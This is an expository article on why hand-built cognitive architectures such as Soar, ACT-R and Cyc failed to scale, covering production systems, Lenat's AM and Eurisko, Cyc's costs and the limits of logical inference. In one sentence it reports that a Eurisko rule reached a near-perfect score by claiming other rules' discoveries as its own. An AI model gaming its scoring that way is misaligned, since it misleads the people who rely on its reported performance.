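# Why Hand-Built, Interpretable Cognitive Architectures Repeatedly Failed to Scale

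## What cognitive architectures are and what they promised

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, control loop and learning mechanisms, meant to produce intelligent behaviour once someone adds knowledge to it. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on such designs since the 1970s. From the 1980s on, several groups hoped to reach general intelligence with these designs or similar ones. The best-known projects are Soar, ACT-R, Cyc, OpenCog and NARS. Their builders relied mostly on parts that people design and can read, such as if-then rules, logical statements and explicit records of facts.

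None of the five reached broad competence. The programs that now come closest are learned systems, usually neural networks, which get their competence mainly from training on data. Language models, the basis of today's leading AI systems, are neural networks trained to predict text. There is still no agreement on why the hand-built architectures stalled. The answer matters in practice because some researchers now propose to make AI safe by building it on a designed architecture that people can inspect.

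### Fixed structure, changing contents

Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, defines a cognitive architecture as a theory of the aspects of thinking that stay constant over time and across domains. The architecture includes the memories and the format of their contents, but not the contents themselves. Langley compares it to the architecture of a building, which covers the floors, rooms and doors but not the tables, chairs and people.

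The idea of a cognitive architecture came from computer hardware. A processor repeats one short routine, fetching an instruction, carrying it out and fetching the next, yet the same machine can keep inventories, play games or edit manuscripts, depending on the program in its memory. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) compares the mind's architecture to the hardware, and its knowledge and goals to what runs on it. *In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025) expresses the relation as system = architecture + variations.

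In practice, it is hard to separate an architecture's fixed design from the knowledge it uses. Rosenbloom, a co-founder of Soar, concedes that most architectures are specified only by their program code, some informal descriptions and the ideas in their developers' heads. This makes failures hard to interpret. When a system cannot do something, the fixed design may be at fault, or the design may be sound and the knowledge missing, and a builder can nearly always hope that only knowledge is missing. Langley considers it an open question whether the abilities that architectures still lack require new mechanisms or only more knowledge.

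### From logic proofs to unified theories

The line of work starts with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theorist, written with the programmer Cliff Shaw, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem in August 1956. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) follows Newell's research from there. Everything in the Logic Theorist was specific to propositional logic, so in 1957 the three men began a successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept the procedure for solving problems separate from the description of any one problem. GPS compared the current situation with the goal and chose an action that would reduce the most important difference. If the action was not yet possible, GPS treated the obstacle as a new problem and applied the same procedure to it. *In Pursuit of Mind* gives the example of a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo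 Park, California. The obvious action is to fly, but the traveller must first get to the airport and buy a ticket.

GPS had a weakness that many later systems shared. A programmer had to formulate each problem for it, which meant deciding in advance which actions were available and which facts about the situation mattered.

Newell and Simon also compared GPS with transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving puzzles, and found an imperfect match. Many of the people's choices seemed to draw on separate pieces of knowledge, each used when it fitted the situation, and did not follow from the distance to the goal. This led them to the production rule, an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the contents of working memory, the small, changing store of what the system is currently dealing with. A program made of such rules is a production system. No rule calls another, and the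 order in which they act depends entirely on what working memory holds at each moment.

In 1973 Newell turned this into a programme for psychology. He complained in a paper that experiments on isolated effects would never add up to an account of the mind. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), a blog post that borrows the paper's title, describes one of the remedies, which he worked on afterwards: building one general-purpose system that can perform all mental tasks.

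The first large-scale attempt to do this went badly. Production systems of the time were small, and nobody knew whether one with tens of thousands of rules could run fast enough, where so many rules would come from, or how a person could understand them. Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started a project on large production systems in 1975. By 1976 they had concluded that writing rules one at a time would not work and that the system would have to learn from instruction. None of the programs they built could take general instructions, and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure", though it produced a widely used rule language, OPS5, and the people who went on to build Soar.

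Newell's fullest statement of the goal is his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, which argues that "a single system (mind) produces all aspects of behavior" and that a theory of one component is in trouble from the start. He used Soar as the worked example, but wrote in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992) that the field was not ready for a single theory and needed several attempts.

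### The recognise-act cycle

A production system runs by repeating three steps, which together make up the recognise-act cycle. It matches all its rules against working memory, selects among those that match, and carries out the selected rule's action, which usually changes working memory and so changes what will match next. Three rules are enough to get the traveller to California:

1. If the goal is to reach Menlo Park and the traveller has no ticket, buy a ticket.
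2. If the goal is to reach Menlo Park and the traveller is at the office, take a cab to the airport.
3. If the goal is to reach Menlo Park and the traveller is at the airport with a ticket, fly to Menlo Park.

Suppose that when several rules match, the one highest on the list acts.

| Cycle | Working memory at the start | Rules that match | Rule that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: Menlo Park. At the office. No ticket. | 1 and 2 | 1 |
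| 2 | Goal: Menlo Park. At the office. Ticket. | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Goal: Menlo Park. At the airport. Ticket. | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Goal: Menlo Park. In Menlo Park. Ticket. | none | none; the run ends |

Two rules match in the first cycle, so the system must choose between them. Researchers call this conflict resolution, and list order is the simplest method. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes two others. ACT-R selects one rule per cycle, based on how well each rule matches and a number that records how useful it has been. Soar's matching rules work in parallel to propose and compare actions, and Soar then picks one action. In models of human behaviour, each cycle represents about 50 milliseconds of thought.

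The example also shows one way such programs go wrong. Suppose the author makes Rule 3 more realistic, so that flying uses up the ticket. The traveller now lands in Menlo Park without one, Rule 1 matches again, and the program buys a second ticket for a journey that is over. The fix is easy (add "and is not yet in Menlo Park" to Rule 1), but the author has to notice that changing Rule 3 broke Rule 1. Newell's 1973 demonstration program has only four rules, yet its printed trace shows something similar. One rule prints a greeting and, because its conditions remain true, prints it again.

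### Generality and transparency

The founders of Soar promised generality, meaning that one fixed design would serve for all tasks. In *SOAR*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) want an architecture that lets a system "perform the full range of cognitive tasks", use every problem-solving method those tasks require, and learn about all aspects of them.

By 1987 Soar had run on more than a dozen standard puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and the eight puzzle (sliding numbered tiles around a small board). It had also run on routine tasks such as simple syllogisms, and on partial copies of existing expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow job. The largest copy covered about a quarter of the work done by R1, a program of some 3,300 rules that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Laird and colleagues also rebuilt small versions of programs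 for parsing language, forming concepts and proving theorems, and remark that "developing them to full-scale performance has not seemed profitable". They list deliberate planning, taking on new tasks without a programmer's help, recovery from faulty learning, and interaction with an outside environment among the parts still missing. These varied but small examples showed that one design could express many kinds of task, but left open whether it could handle any of them at full scale while still handling the others.

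Transparency is the promise that a person can read and explain every step. The table above, for example, is a complete explanation of the traveller's behaviour. The founders stated this promise less directly, and it follows mostly from the notation. Laird and colleagues write that Soar holds each task in an "explicit symbolic representation" and works on it by operating on those symbols. Newell recalled in 1991 that he had arrived at production rules while looking for "the right programming schema to make it clear" whether people were acting on the same conditions at different points in a puzzle. Legibility was therefore part of the reason for choosing rules.

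The builders themselves worried in the 1970s that a system with thousands of rules would be hard to understand. Newell and colleagues add that even a simple architecture affects behaviour in ways that are hard to see, because the programs running on it obscure them. Numbers also complicate interpretation. ACT-R's predecessors attached strengths to rules and gave each memory an activation, a running score of how recently and how often the system had used it. Langley notes that Soar, once almost purely symbolic, now also uses numerical scores in its decisions.

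### Five projects with different aims

- Soar began in 1982 at Carnegie Mellon, where John Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom developed it. Its main aim is to support AI agents with general abilities, and it learns by "chunking", which turns the result of solving a problem into a new rule.
- ACT-R dates from 1993 and is the work of the psychologist John Anderson, also at Carnegie Mellon, who had published earlier ACT models since 1976. Its main aim is to model the human mind closely enough to predict how people behave in experiments.
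- Cyc began in 1984 under Douglas Lenat at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its aim is to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, in a logical language from which a program can draw conclusions.
- OpenCog started in 2008 as an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel. It aims at artificial general intelligence by having several different methods of reasoning and learning work on one shared store of knowledge.
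- NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, grew out of work that Pei Wang began in the 1980s and set out in a doctoral thesis in 1995. It aims at a general reasoner that copes with too little knowledge and too little time.

"Failure" therefore means different things for different systems. ACT-R fails by its own standard if its predictions do not fit human data. An ACT-R model that reproduces people's arithmetic errors is a success, even though a calculator is more accurate. Cyc is a knowledge base (a store of explicit statements) with reasoning programs attached, and it can fail by leaving out what users need, answering too slowly or costing too much to write. Only Soar, OpenCog and NARS were meant mainly to produce a generally capable machine.

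The literature does not always distinguish these aims. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, count ACT-R among the few architectures that explicitly pursue general intelligence, along with Soar, NARS and CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog. They say that Cyc makes no such claim but note that another survey lists it as a general-intelligence architecture.

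The five are a small part of what people tried. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated in 2016 that there were around three hundred cognitive architectures and that at least a third of the projects were active. They examined 84 that had a working implementation and at least one practical application. Interest in purely symbolic designs was strongest from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and most new architectures after 2000 were hybrids that mixed symbols with numerical or neural methods. It is hard to blame the outcome on one team's mistakes when there were so many projects, although many of the designs shared assumptions and could have shared a flaw.

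### What it would mean to scale

A system scales if it gains breadth and competence as people add knowledge, computing power or labour, at a cost they can still afford. Four quantities make this measurable:

- the amount of knowledge, counted in rules, statements or stored facts;
- the breadth of tasks the system can do without a redesign;
- the cost of each addition, both in human labour and in the computing time needed to search a larger store;
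- the gain in performance for each further unit of knowledge, labour or computing.

Progress on one dimension is little evidence of progress on the others. R1 had thousands of rules but did only one job, while Soar in 1987 could do dozens of tasks, most of them toy problems that need very little knowledge. Newell proposed his own measure of breadth, which Anderson and Lebiere (2003) later developed into a test with multiple criteria in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*. He wanted a single architecture to meet all of his requirements, which include acting in real time, using language, learning from experience and drawing on vast amounts of knowledge.

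The effort of adding statements determined much of Cyc's history, since people wrote them by hand over decades. Each addition can also take more work as a system grows. Changing the traveller's third rule meant checking two others, but adding rule 3,301 to a program like R1 may mean checking many more.

The gain per unit of added resources is the hardest of the four to find in the record. In 1987, Laird and colleagues summarised Soar's scope as a list of tasks, methods and kinds of learning, noting how complete each was. The list shows Soar's breadth, but readers can't estimate from it how much better Soar would have become with ten times the rules or computing power.

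## Writing common sense by hand: Cyc's knowledge base

Douglas Lenat started Cyc because two of his earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, had stopped making new discoveries. Both relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try next. Lenat came to believe that any set of heuristics would soon stop being productive without a large body of everyday knowledge, and with Cyc he tried to have people write that knowledge by hand.

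### AM and Eurisko

AM, Lenat's doctoral project of 1976, explored elementary mathematics. It defined new concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures, but it proved nothing. Lenat (1979) describes the method in *AM article for AI Handbook*. The program started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, and more than 200 heuristics. Each concept had 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most of the slots were blank. AM kept a list of jobs, such as "fill in examples of primes", and scored each one based on the reasons for doing it. It took the job with the highest score, applied the relevant heuristics, and went back to the list. The heuristics could fill in slots, create concepts or add new jobs.

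AM got from sets to numbers in a few steps. It looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to try a weaker condition whenever a condition failed ten times as often as it held. Weakening "is the same set as" produced "has the same length as", which is a first step towards counting. Another heuristic was to take any function whose results can be ordered and study the inputs that give extreme results. If the function lists a number's divisors, the numbers with the shortest lists (apart from 1) are the primes.

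In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians, and conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation. Then the good results stopped coming. Lenat thought this was because AM could find new concepts but not new heuristics to go with them. Liu writes in *Cyc*, a critical history from 2025, that each interesting discovery drew on roughly two dozen heuristics and each heuristic contributed to roughly two dozen discoveries. The number of discoveries is therefore about equal to the number of heuristics, so AM could make only a limited number of discoveries with a fixed set of heuristics.

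Lenat designed Eurisko to remove this limit by searching for heuristics as well. It became famous through a war game called Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that a single ship involved some fifty design factors. Lenat won the 1981 championship with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small missiles, while most entrants brought about 20 large ones. He won again in 1982 under revised rules. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40 per cent, because every morning he had deleted the bad heuristics from the night's run and added better ones. Eurisko also eventually stopped making useful discoveries. Its search for heuristics depended on rules about heuristics, which had the same weakness.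 One rule reached a near-perfect score just by recording other rules' discoveries as its own.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed part of AM's success to its notation. AM's definitions were small programs in Lisp, a programming language close to mathematics, so a small change to one definition often produced another meaningful definition. The same sort of change to a heuristic nearly always produced nonsense.

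Other researchers doubted how much anyone had learned from AM. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure of AI because nobody had run follow-up studies on why it succeeded and failed where it did. Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed. Wolfram points out in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that generating true theorems is easy, and that it is unclear how far the choice of "interesting" ones reflects the social history of mathematics. This matters for AM because Lenat watched its output and gave the concepts he recognised their familiar names.

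The evidence that led to Cyc was thus two programs and a plausible explanation of why they had stalled, with no controlled tests. Lenat and Brown's point about notation does not by itself justify building Cyc. If AM did well because Lisp suited mathematics, a million facts about daily life would not obviously make good heuristics easier to find.

### Why common sense, and why by hand

Lenat argued that people seldom run out of ideas because they can borrow from everything else they know. A doctor who is stuck on an infection can think of it as an invasion and try to contain it. In *CYC*, the project's founding paper, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) expected a program to find such analogies once it had broad enough knowledge.

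Their other argument concerned expert systems, which worked well in one narrow field and failed absurdly outside it. Lenat liked to tell how one of them diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles, a story that Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) repeats. The 1985 paper gives a subtler example, a medical program with the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the patient has x. The rule looks sensible to people because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are, but the program has only labels for these things, which could just as well be F083 and F002. If "asked in an interview" were linked to general knowledge about communication and memory, Cyc could infer that the rule fails when the patient misunderstands the question, does not want to give the true answer, or remembers wrongly.

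*CYC* (Lenat, 1995), a progress report after ten years, argues that the obvious shortcut, having a program learn common sense from text, is circular because understanding text already requires common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader can tell who "they" are only by already knowing something about police and demonstrators. "Learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", Lenat wrote. People would therefore have to write the first million or so statements before the program could start to read.

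This plan faced the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the limit set by how slowly people can put what they know into a form that a program can use. Builders of expert systems had already met this limit in single fields, and Cyc was meant to cover all fields. Lenat and colleagues thought the problem would ease once the knowledge base was large, because a new entry would nearly always resemble an old one that an editor could copy and change slightly.

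### What it takes to enter a sentence

Even a plain sentence can take a lot of work to encode. An encyclopedia article on grebes, a family of water birds, mentioned their small wings, and Lenat and colleagues counted six things this could mean. For instance, the wings might be short in absolute terms, or short compared with those of other water birds. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than those of other water birds. The team created a separate relation for each reading, and an editor had to pick the right one.

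Events cause a different difficulty. The natural way to write "John gave Mary a book" is as a relation with three places:

`gave(John, Mary, Book134)`

The trouble starts when someone wants to add that it happened in August, since the relation has no place for a date. A fourth place would solve that, until someone wants to add that it happened in the library. Cyc's authors instead treated the giving as a thing in its own right, which philosophers call reifying the event, and attached facts to it one by one. In simplified notation:

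`isa(Event123, Giving)`
`giver(Event123, John)`
`recipient(Event123, Mary)`
`objectGiven(Event123, Book134)`
`month(Event123, August)`

Anyone can now add a line about the library without changing the others. But a program cannot yet conclude from these lines that Mary has the book. It also needs a general rule, such as "after any giving, the recipient has the object and the giver does not". That rule needs exceptions, because John can give Mary a cold and still have it.

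Most of the labour went into such background facts. The first article that Lenat and colleagues encoded was three sentences about coke, the fuel, and it soon required dozens of new entries. Its author had assumed readers know, for example, that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless the product is worth more than what goes in. Another test was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To connect them, a program must infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. The team explained how he would have heard by the publicity that surrounds famous people, then explained that publicity by people's reasons for passing on news, and ended up drafting a tree of human goals. They expected such chains of explanation to end fairly quickly in basic facts about physics, economics and motives.

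### Contexts and missing exceptions

One of Lenat's examples of common sense is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is false during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can see neither. In a single pool of facts, "you can see people's noses" and "you cannot see anything" would contradict each other. Cyc's developers later divided the pool into contexts, or microtheories. The statements in each context share certain assumptions, such as that there is enough light or that everyone involved is healthy and awake. To use a statement from one context in another, the system must also carry over any assumptions that the two do not share. Within a context, most statements are true only by default, so a more specific statement can override them.

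Microtheories also let Cyc store conflicting beliefs, such as those of two religions, without treating either as true or deriving nonsense from the pair. But the person entering knowledge also had to choose which microtheory, or context, it belonged in. In 1995 Cyc had dozens of general contexts and hundreds of specialised ones, such as weddings, camping trips and office life. By 2010 there were more than 20,000, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, whom Liu quotes, reported that year that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right one. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues had predicted that the knowledge base would get harder to navigate as it grew, and had hoped that better graphics would compensate. If choosing a context takes minutes, it reduces the time saved by copying and editing.

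The hardest entries to write are those that nobody thinks of. In one early case, which Liu retells from a 2001 magazine article, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue remains a statue after someone melts it down. The knowledge base included the fact that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but not the fact that a statue depends on its shape. Without that second fact, nothing stopped the inference engine, the program that draws the conclusions, from applying the same principle to the statue.

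That gap is easy to close, and a general distinction between materials and shaped objects closes many others. Lenat's 1995 list of everyday truths includes the related fact that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. However, an editor can't find missing facts by looking through the knowledge base. Usually, a person discovers one after noticing that the system has made a mistake. A million statements can be combined in far too many ways for anyone to check.

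### The 1985 plan and the moving date

Lenat and colleagues planned to build Cyc's knowledge base in two phases. First, they would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They expected to have about 10,000 entries by then, half of them general common-sense concepts. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing. They estimated that this second phase would take about 150 person-years, assuming that each person encoded one paragraph a day and that most articles were one paragraph long.

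The plan depended on articles needing fewer new common-sense entries as the knowledge base grew. In 1985 an average article still required dozens. The team guessed that after the first few thousand articles, the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. They said that if they could not cover all 400 types of article within a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project".

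The team then decided that what encyclopedias leave out mattered more than what they contain. Around 1990 they also replaced their original notation, in which each concept was a form with slots, as in AM. That notation was awkward for relations among three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"), beliefs about beliefs, and statements about other statements. They moved to a more expressive logic and re-entered the knowledge by hand, which helps to explain why the reported total was about a million assertions in both 1990 and 1995.

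Meanwhile, the point at which Cyc was expected to begin learning by itself kept changing. Most of the figures below come from Liu's collection of Lenat's talks, papers and interviews, but the 1995 figures are Lenat's own.

| Date of statement | Assertions at the time | What Lenat expected or announced |
|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 1 million | Enough knowledge by 1995 for Cyc to learn by reading |
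| 1995 | 1 million | The transition to reading and machine learning is near; very high hopes for the next 10 years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, about what a typical person knows; all of humanity's knowledge by 2011 |
| 2015 | 15 million | The groundwork for learning is 95 per cent complete |

The 2001 forecast depended on the public taking over much of the work. Cycorp, which had run the project since the end of 1994, released a free subset called OpenCyc and later an online game in which players judged whether statements were true. The public did not contribute on the scale expected, and Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017.

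MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that in March 2016 Lenat cited "the doneness of Cyc" as the reason for a new push to sell the system. He said there was still work to do, but that most of the missing knowledge belonged to specific fields such as finance or oncology. Cyc still fell short of the original plan because it could not learn by reading. In 2023, its staff still checked every new axiom by hand before adding it.

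The amount of knowledge Cyc was said to need rose as the target date slipped. In the early 1980s Lenat thought a million axioms would be a critical mass. By 1991 he was talking about 10 million facts, and in 2015, with 15 million assertions in place, Cyc was still 5 per cent short. A threshold that rises whenever the system reaches it cannot be tested. Although too little knowledge could explain any single shortfall, the repeated misses count against the idea that volume alone would trigger learning.

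It is harder to tell whether Cyc's common-sense knowledge levelled off as the founders had hoped. Liu's figures show the number of assertions doubling about every six years, with no sign of a plateau. But these totals combine everyday knowledge with specialist knowledge for paying clients, so the everyday part could have levelled off while the total kept growing.

### What one assertion cost

Liu puts Cyc's totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That comes to $6.67 and, assuming a 2,000-hour working year, 8 minutes of labour per assertion.

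According to Lenat, a "person-century" of effort had produced about a million handwritten axioms by 1995, or 12 minutes of work per axiom. At $100,000 per person-year, the rate implied by Liu's totals, each axiom cost about $10. The average cost per axiom over the whole project is only a third lower than in its first decade, although adding axioms was supposed to get much faster as the knowledge base grew. The comparison is rough, because the labour figures also include work on the reasoning software and for clients, and those shares must have changed over time.

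Individual assertions varied widely around both averages. Lenat later estimated that a single rule takes about 80 minutes, including the time to elicit it from someone, test it and correct it. At that pace, 2,000 person-years would yield at most 3 million rules. The other nine-tenths of the assertions must have taken much less time. Many were probably simple entries such as "surgeons are doctors", or material that programs extracted from other sources and people only checked.

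Liu also gives costs by period: $5 per assertion from 1990 to 2010, and $0.70 after 2015. These do not fit the overall average, which is higher than both. The periods leave out the years before 1990 and between 2010 and 2015, but those gaps are too small to explain the difference. If 15 million assertions cost $0.70 each after 2015, they account for about $10 million, which leaves $190 million for the first 15 million, or more than $12 each. Liu's essay also reports $60 million spent by 2002 and 1.5 million assertions in 2001, which gives $40 each. The $5 figure therefore cannot be total spending divided by total assertions. It may cover only the labour of entry, or it may use a broader count of assertions. Counts differ a good deal. In 1995, for example, Lenat separated the million handwritten axioms from "millions more" that Cyc had inferred and stored.

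Adding knowledge to Cyc may well have taken less work after 2015, but that would be weak evidence that the existing knowledge had begun to help add more. As Liu notes, much of the later material probably came from clients' business rules, which somebody had already written down. Turning a written rule into logic is easier than working out what everyone knows about an everyday subject such as statues.

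Lenat regarded the number of assertions as "a red herring". Cyc contained about a thousand occupations and one general rule that a person in one occupation is unlikely to be in another, unless one is a special case of the other. That rule replaces a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". By this reasoning, a few good rules are worth more than many cheap facts, and a falling cost per assertion could even mean that the average assertion contributes less.

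### Lenat's defence and Cycorp today

Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had begun Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success", but had seen no alternative. In 1986 he had estimated that it would need at least 1,000 person-years and 250,000 rules, and probably twice as much. The project took almost exactly 2,000 person-years, but the knowledge base grew to 60 times the doubled estimate of 500,000 rules and still did not learn by itself.

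Lenat could also point to customers. Stanford Magazine lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic. The clinic, a large American hospital group, used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request like "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation) and receive a list, with the chain of reasoning behind each name. According to Lenat, the project needed about 120,000 new assertions, but 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already in the knowledge base. If that is right, it is the best sign that the general knowledge base saved work on a real task. Even so, at the project's average of 8 minutes per assertion, adding the new ones would have taken eight person-years for one client.

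The bottleneck therefore recurred with every sale. Michael Stewart ran Lucid, the company set up to market Cyc. He told MIT Technology Review that for each client, his staff interviewed experts, read the organisation's documents and entered that knowledge into the system.

Lenat died in August 2023. His last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), still defended explicit knowledge that people have selected and checked, but proposed combining it with language models. Cycorp was still in business in 2025, selling systems for specialised uses. Liu found no sign that year that Cyc had started to learn by itself. Cycorp did not reply when Liu wrote to ask how large the knowledge base was, what a new fact cost and whether anyone had tested Cyc on public benchmarks.

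## Drawing conclusions from millions of statements: Cyc's reasoning engines

A store of facts is useful only if a program can draw conclusions from it quickly enough to answer people's questions. Cyc could not derive every conclusion in advance. Lenat and Marcus put the number of conclusions one reasoning step away from its knowledge base at tens of billions, and the number a few steps away at trillions of trillions. The inference engine therefore has to start from a question and search for the statements relevant to it.

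### Working backwards from a question

One standard way to do this is backward chaining. The program takes the question as a goal and looks for a rule whose conclusion matches it. The conditions of that rule become new goals, which the program handles the same way until it reaches facts it already has.

An example from Lenat and Marcus illustrates the method. A person, here called Ann, sees her daughter Beth take her first step, and the question is whether Ann is smiling. Six common-sense rules connect the facts to the answer.

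| Step | Goal | Rule | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann is smiling | Happy people smile | Ann is happy |
| 2 | Ann is happy | People are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something significant | Ann loves Beth; Beth has achieved something significant; Ann knows about it |
| 3 | Ann loves Beth | People love their children | Beth is Ann's child |
| 4 | Beth is Ann's child | Daughters are children | Nothing: Beth is Ann's daughter |
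| 5 | Beth has achieved something significant | A first step is a significant achievement | Nothing: this was Beth's first step |
| 6 | Ann knows about it | Someone who sees an event knows who did what | Nothing: Ann saw it |

Lenat and Marcus instead assume that Ann is not smiling and use the same rules to combine statements until two of them contradict each other. In both versions, the list of steps also explains why the conclusion follows.

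The table shows only the right choices. A large knowledge base would have many other rules for concluding that someone is smiling, because people also smile for photographs, at guests and out of embarrassment. The program cannot determine in advance which rule leads back to known facts, and each wrong one adds conditions to prove, which have rules of their own. If 10 rules apply at every step, a six-step argument has up to 10⁶, or a million, paths. In general, an argument of *d* steps with *b* applicable rules at each step has up to *bᵈ* paths. At a million paths a second, checking them all would take one second for six steps, nearly three hours for ten, and more than 30 years for fifteen.

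More knowledge can make the search larger. If a knowledge base grows until 20 rules apply at each step instead of 10, a six-step search becomes 64 times as large. Cyc's founders expected each new statement to make the next one easier to add, but each new statement also gives a general search method one more thing to try.

Programs can avoid much of this work. In Ann's case, a program can settle the three conditions from step 2 separately, so that a wrong step on one does not multiply the work on the others. Knowing where the argument has to end also helps. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers first used statistics to find correlations between mutations in patients' DNA and their diseases. Most were noise. Cyc then looked for a chain of causes from a given mutation to a given disease, and one such chain took about ten steps to reach early osteoporosis. Lenat and Marcus report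 that this was exponentially faster than asking Cyc to propose causal chains without a target. The arithmetic above suggests why. Two five-step searches that meet in the middle involve up to 200,000 paths, while one ten-step search involves up to ten billion.

Questions with no answer take the most computation, since the program can stop only after every path has failed, and some paths never end. For example, one rule might be that Ann is an ancestor of Carl if she is an ancestor of one of Carl's ancestors. To show that Ann is an ancestor of that ancestor, the program can apply the same rule again, and so on forever.

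### Expressiveness, speed and completeness

The designer of a reasoning system wants a language that can express anything, quick answers, and completeness, which means finding every conclusion that follows from the stored statements. *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) explains why no system can have all three.

They start from first-order logic, the standard formal language with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". No program can always decide correctly whether one sentence of first-order logic follows from a given set of others. Removing "all" and "some" makes the problem solvable, but probably not in a reasonable time. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With 50 statements that could each be true or false, there are about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) combinations. Switching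 to English does not help, because English can express everything that first-order logic can.

An ordinary database avoids the problem because it can express less. Suppose it lists two computer science courses, CSC248 and CSC373. A program can find the number of courses by counting the rows. Now suppose someone adds that CSC148 or CSC149, or both, are also computer science courses, and that CSC373 is the only one with an odd number. There are now three courses, but a program has to rule out CSC149 and infer CSC148 to work that out. A plain table can't even record the "or". Levesque and Brachman observe that the power of first-order logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid", which in this example is that CSC148 is a computer science course.

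Adding one operator to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied a small language for describing types of things, such as "a person whose children are all doctors". The task was to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In the basic language, the time needed grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length, so doubling the length takes at most about four times as long. They then added an operator that narrows a relation by type, for instance from "child" to "male child", and the task became as hard as reasoning in the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

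One of their examples shows why this reasoning is hard. A man whose children are all rich and whose rich children are all surgeons must fit the description "a person whose children are all doctors". Neither half of the first description implies this alone, so a program has to combine them, and longer descriptions can require many such combinations. Brachman and Levesque called the jump in difficulty a "computational cliff", and intuition was a poor guide to which additions to a language would cause it. They also tried adding ways to say "at least two grandchildren", which seemed more likely to make the reasoning intractable but did not. Nebel (1988) concluded from his own result and their work that this kind of reasoning is intractable for any nontrivial description language.

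These results concern the worst case, and a program may do well on most questions. Levesque and Brachman accepted this but replied that nobody can say what an average question looks like. A robot that needs to know whether it is raining cannot wait months for an answer, as a mathematician can for a proof. They also considered stopping the program after a fixed time and having it answer "unknown". This makes it hard to specify what the system will conclude, because the result depends on how the search runs. As they put it, "we can guarantee getting an answer, but not the one we wanted". They preferred to restrict the language instead. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, disputed the advice that general-purpose systems should leave out every construct with a slow worst case.

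Cyc's developers kept the expressive language. Their reasons included sentences like "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother", which have the same grammar but different meanings:

`∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → king(x, y))`
`∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x mother(x, y))`

The first line means that all Swedes have the same king, and the second that each Swede has a mother, who may differ from one Swede to the next. A knowledge graph, which stores only links between pairs of things, cannot express this distinction in general form. Cyc's language, CycL, goes beyond first-order logic to higher-order logic, which also allows general statements about relations. CycL can even describe what the inference engine is currently doing. Lenat and colleagues gave up completeness for expressiveness and efficiency, accepting that Cyc would miss some conclusions that follow from its own knowledge.

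### One rule for mice and moose

An expressive language lets people write far fewer statements. Lenat and Marcus ask how Cyc could know that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. A list of pairs of individuals would need more than 10²⁰ entries. Statements about kinds, such as "no mouse is a moose", would shorten the list, but the 10,000 most common types of living thing still give on the order of a hundred million pairs.

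Cyc's staff instead connected it to the standard biological classification and added one rule. Cyc assumes that any two groups in the classification have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. The rule about occupations from Lenat's 1995 paper works the same way.

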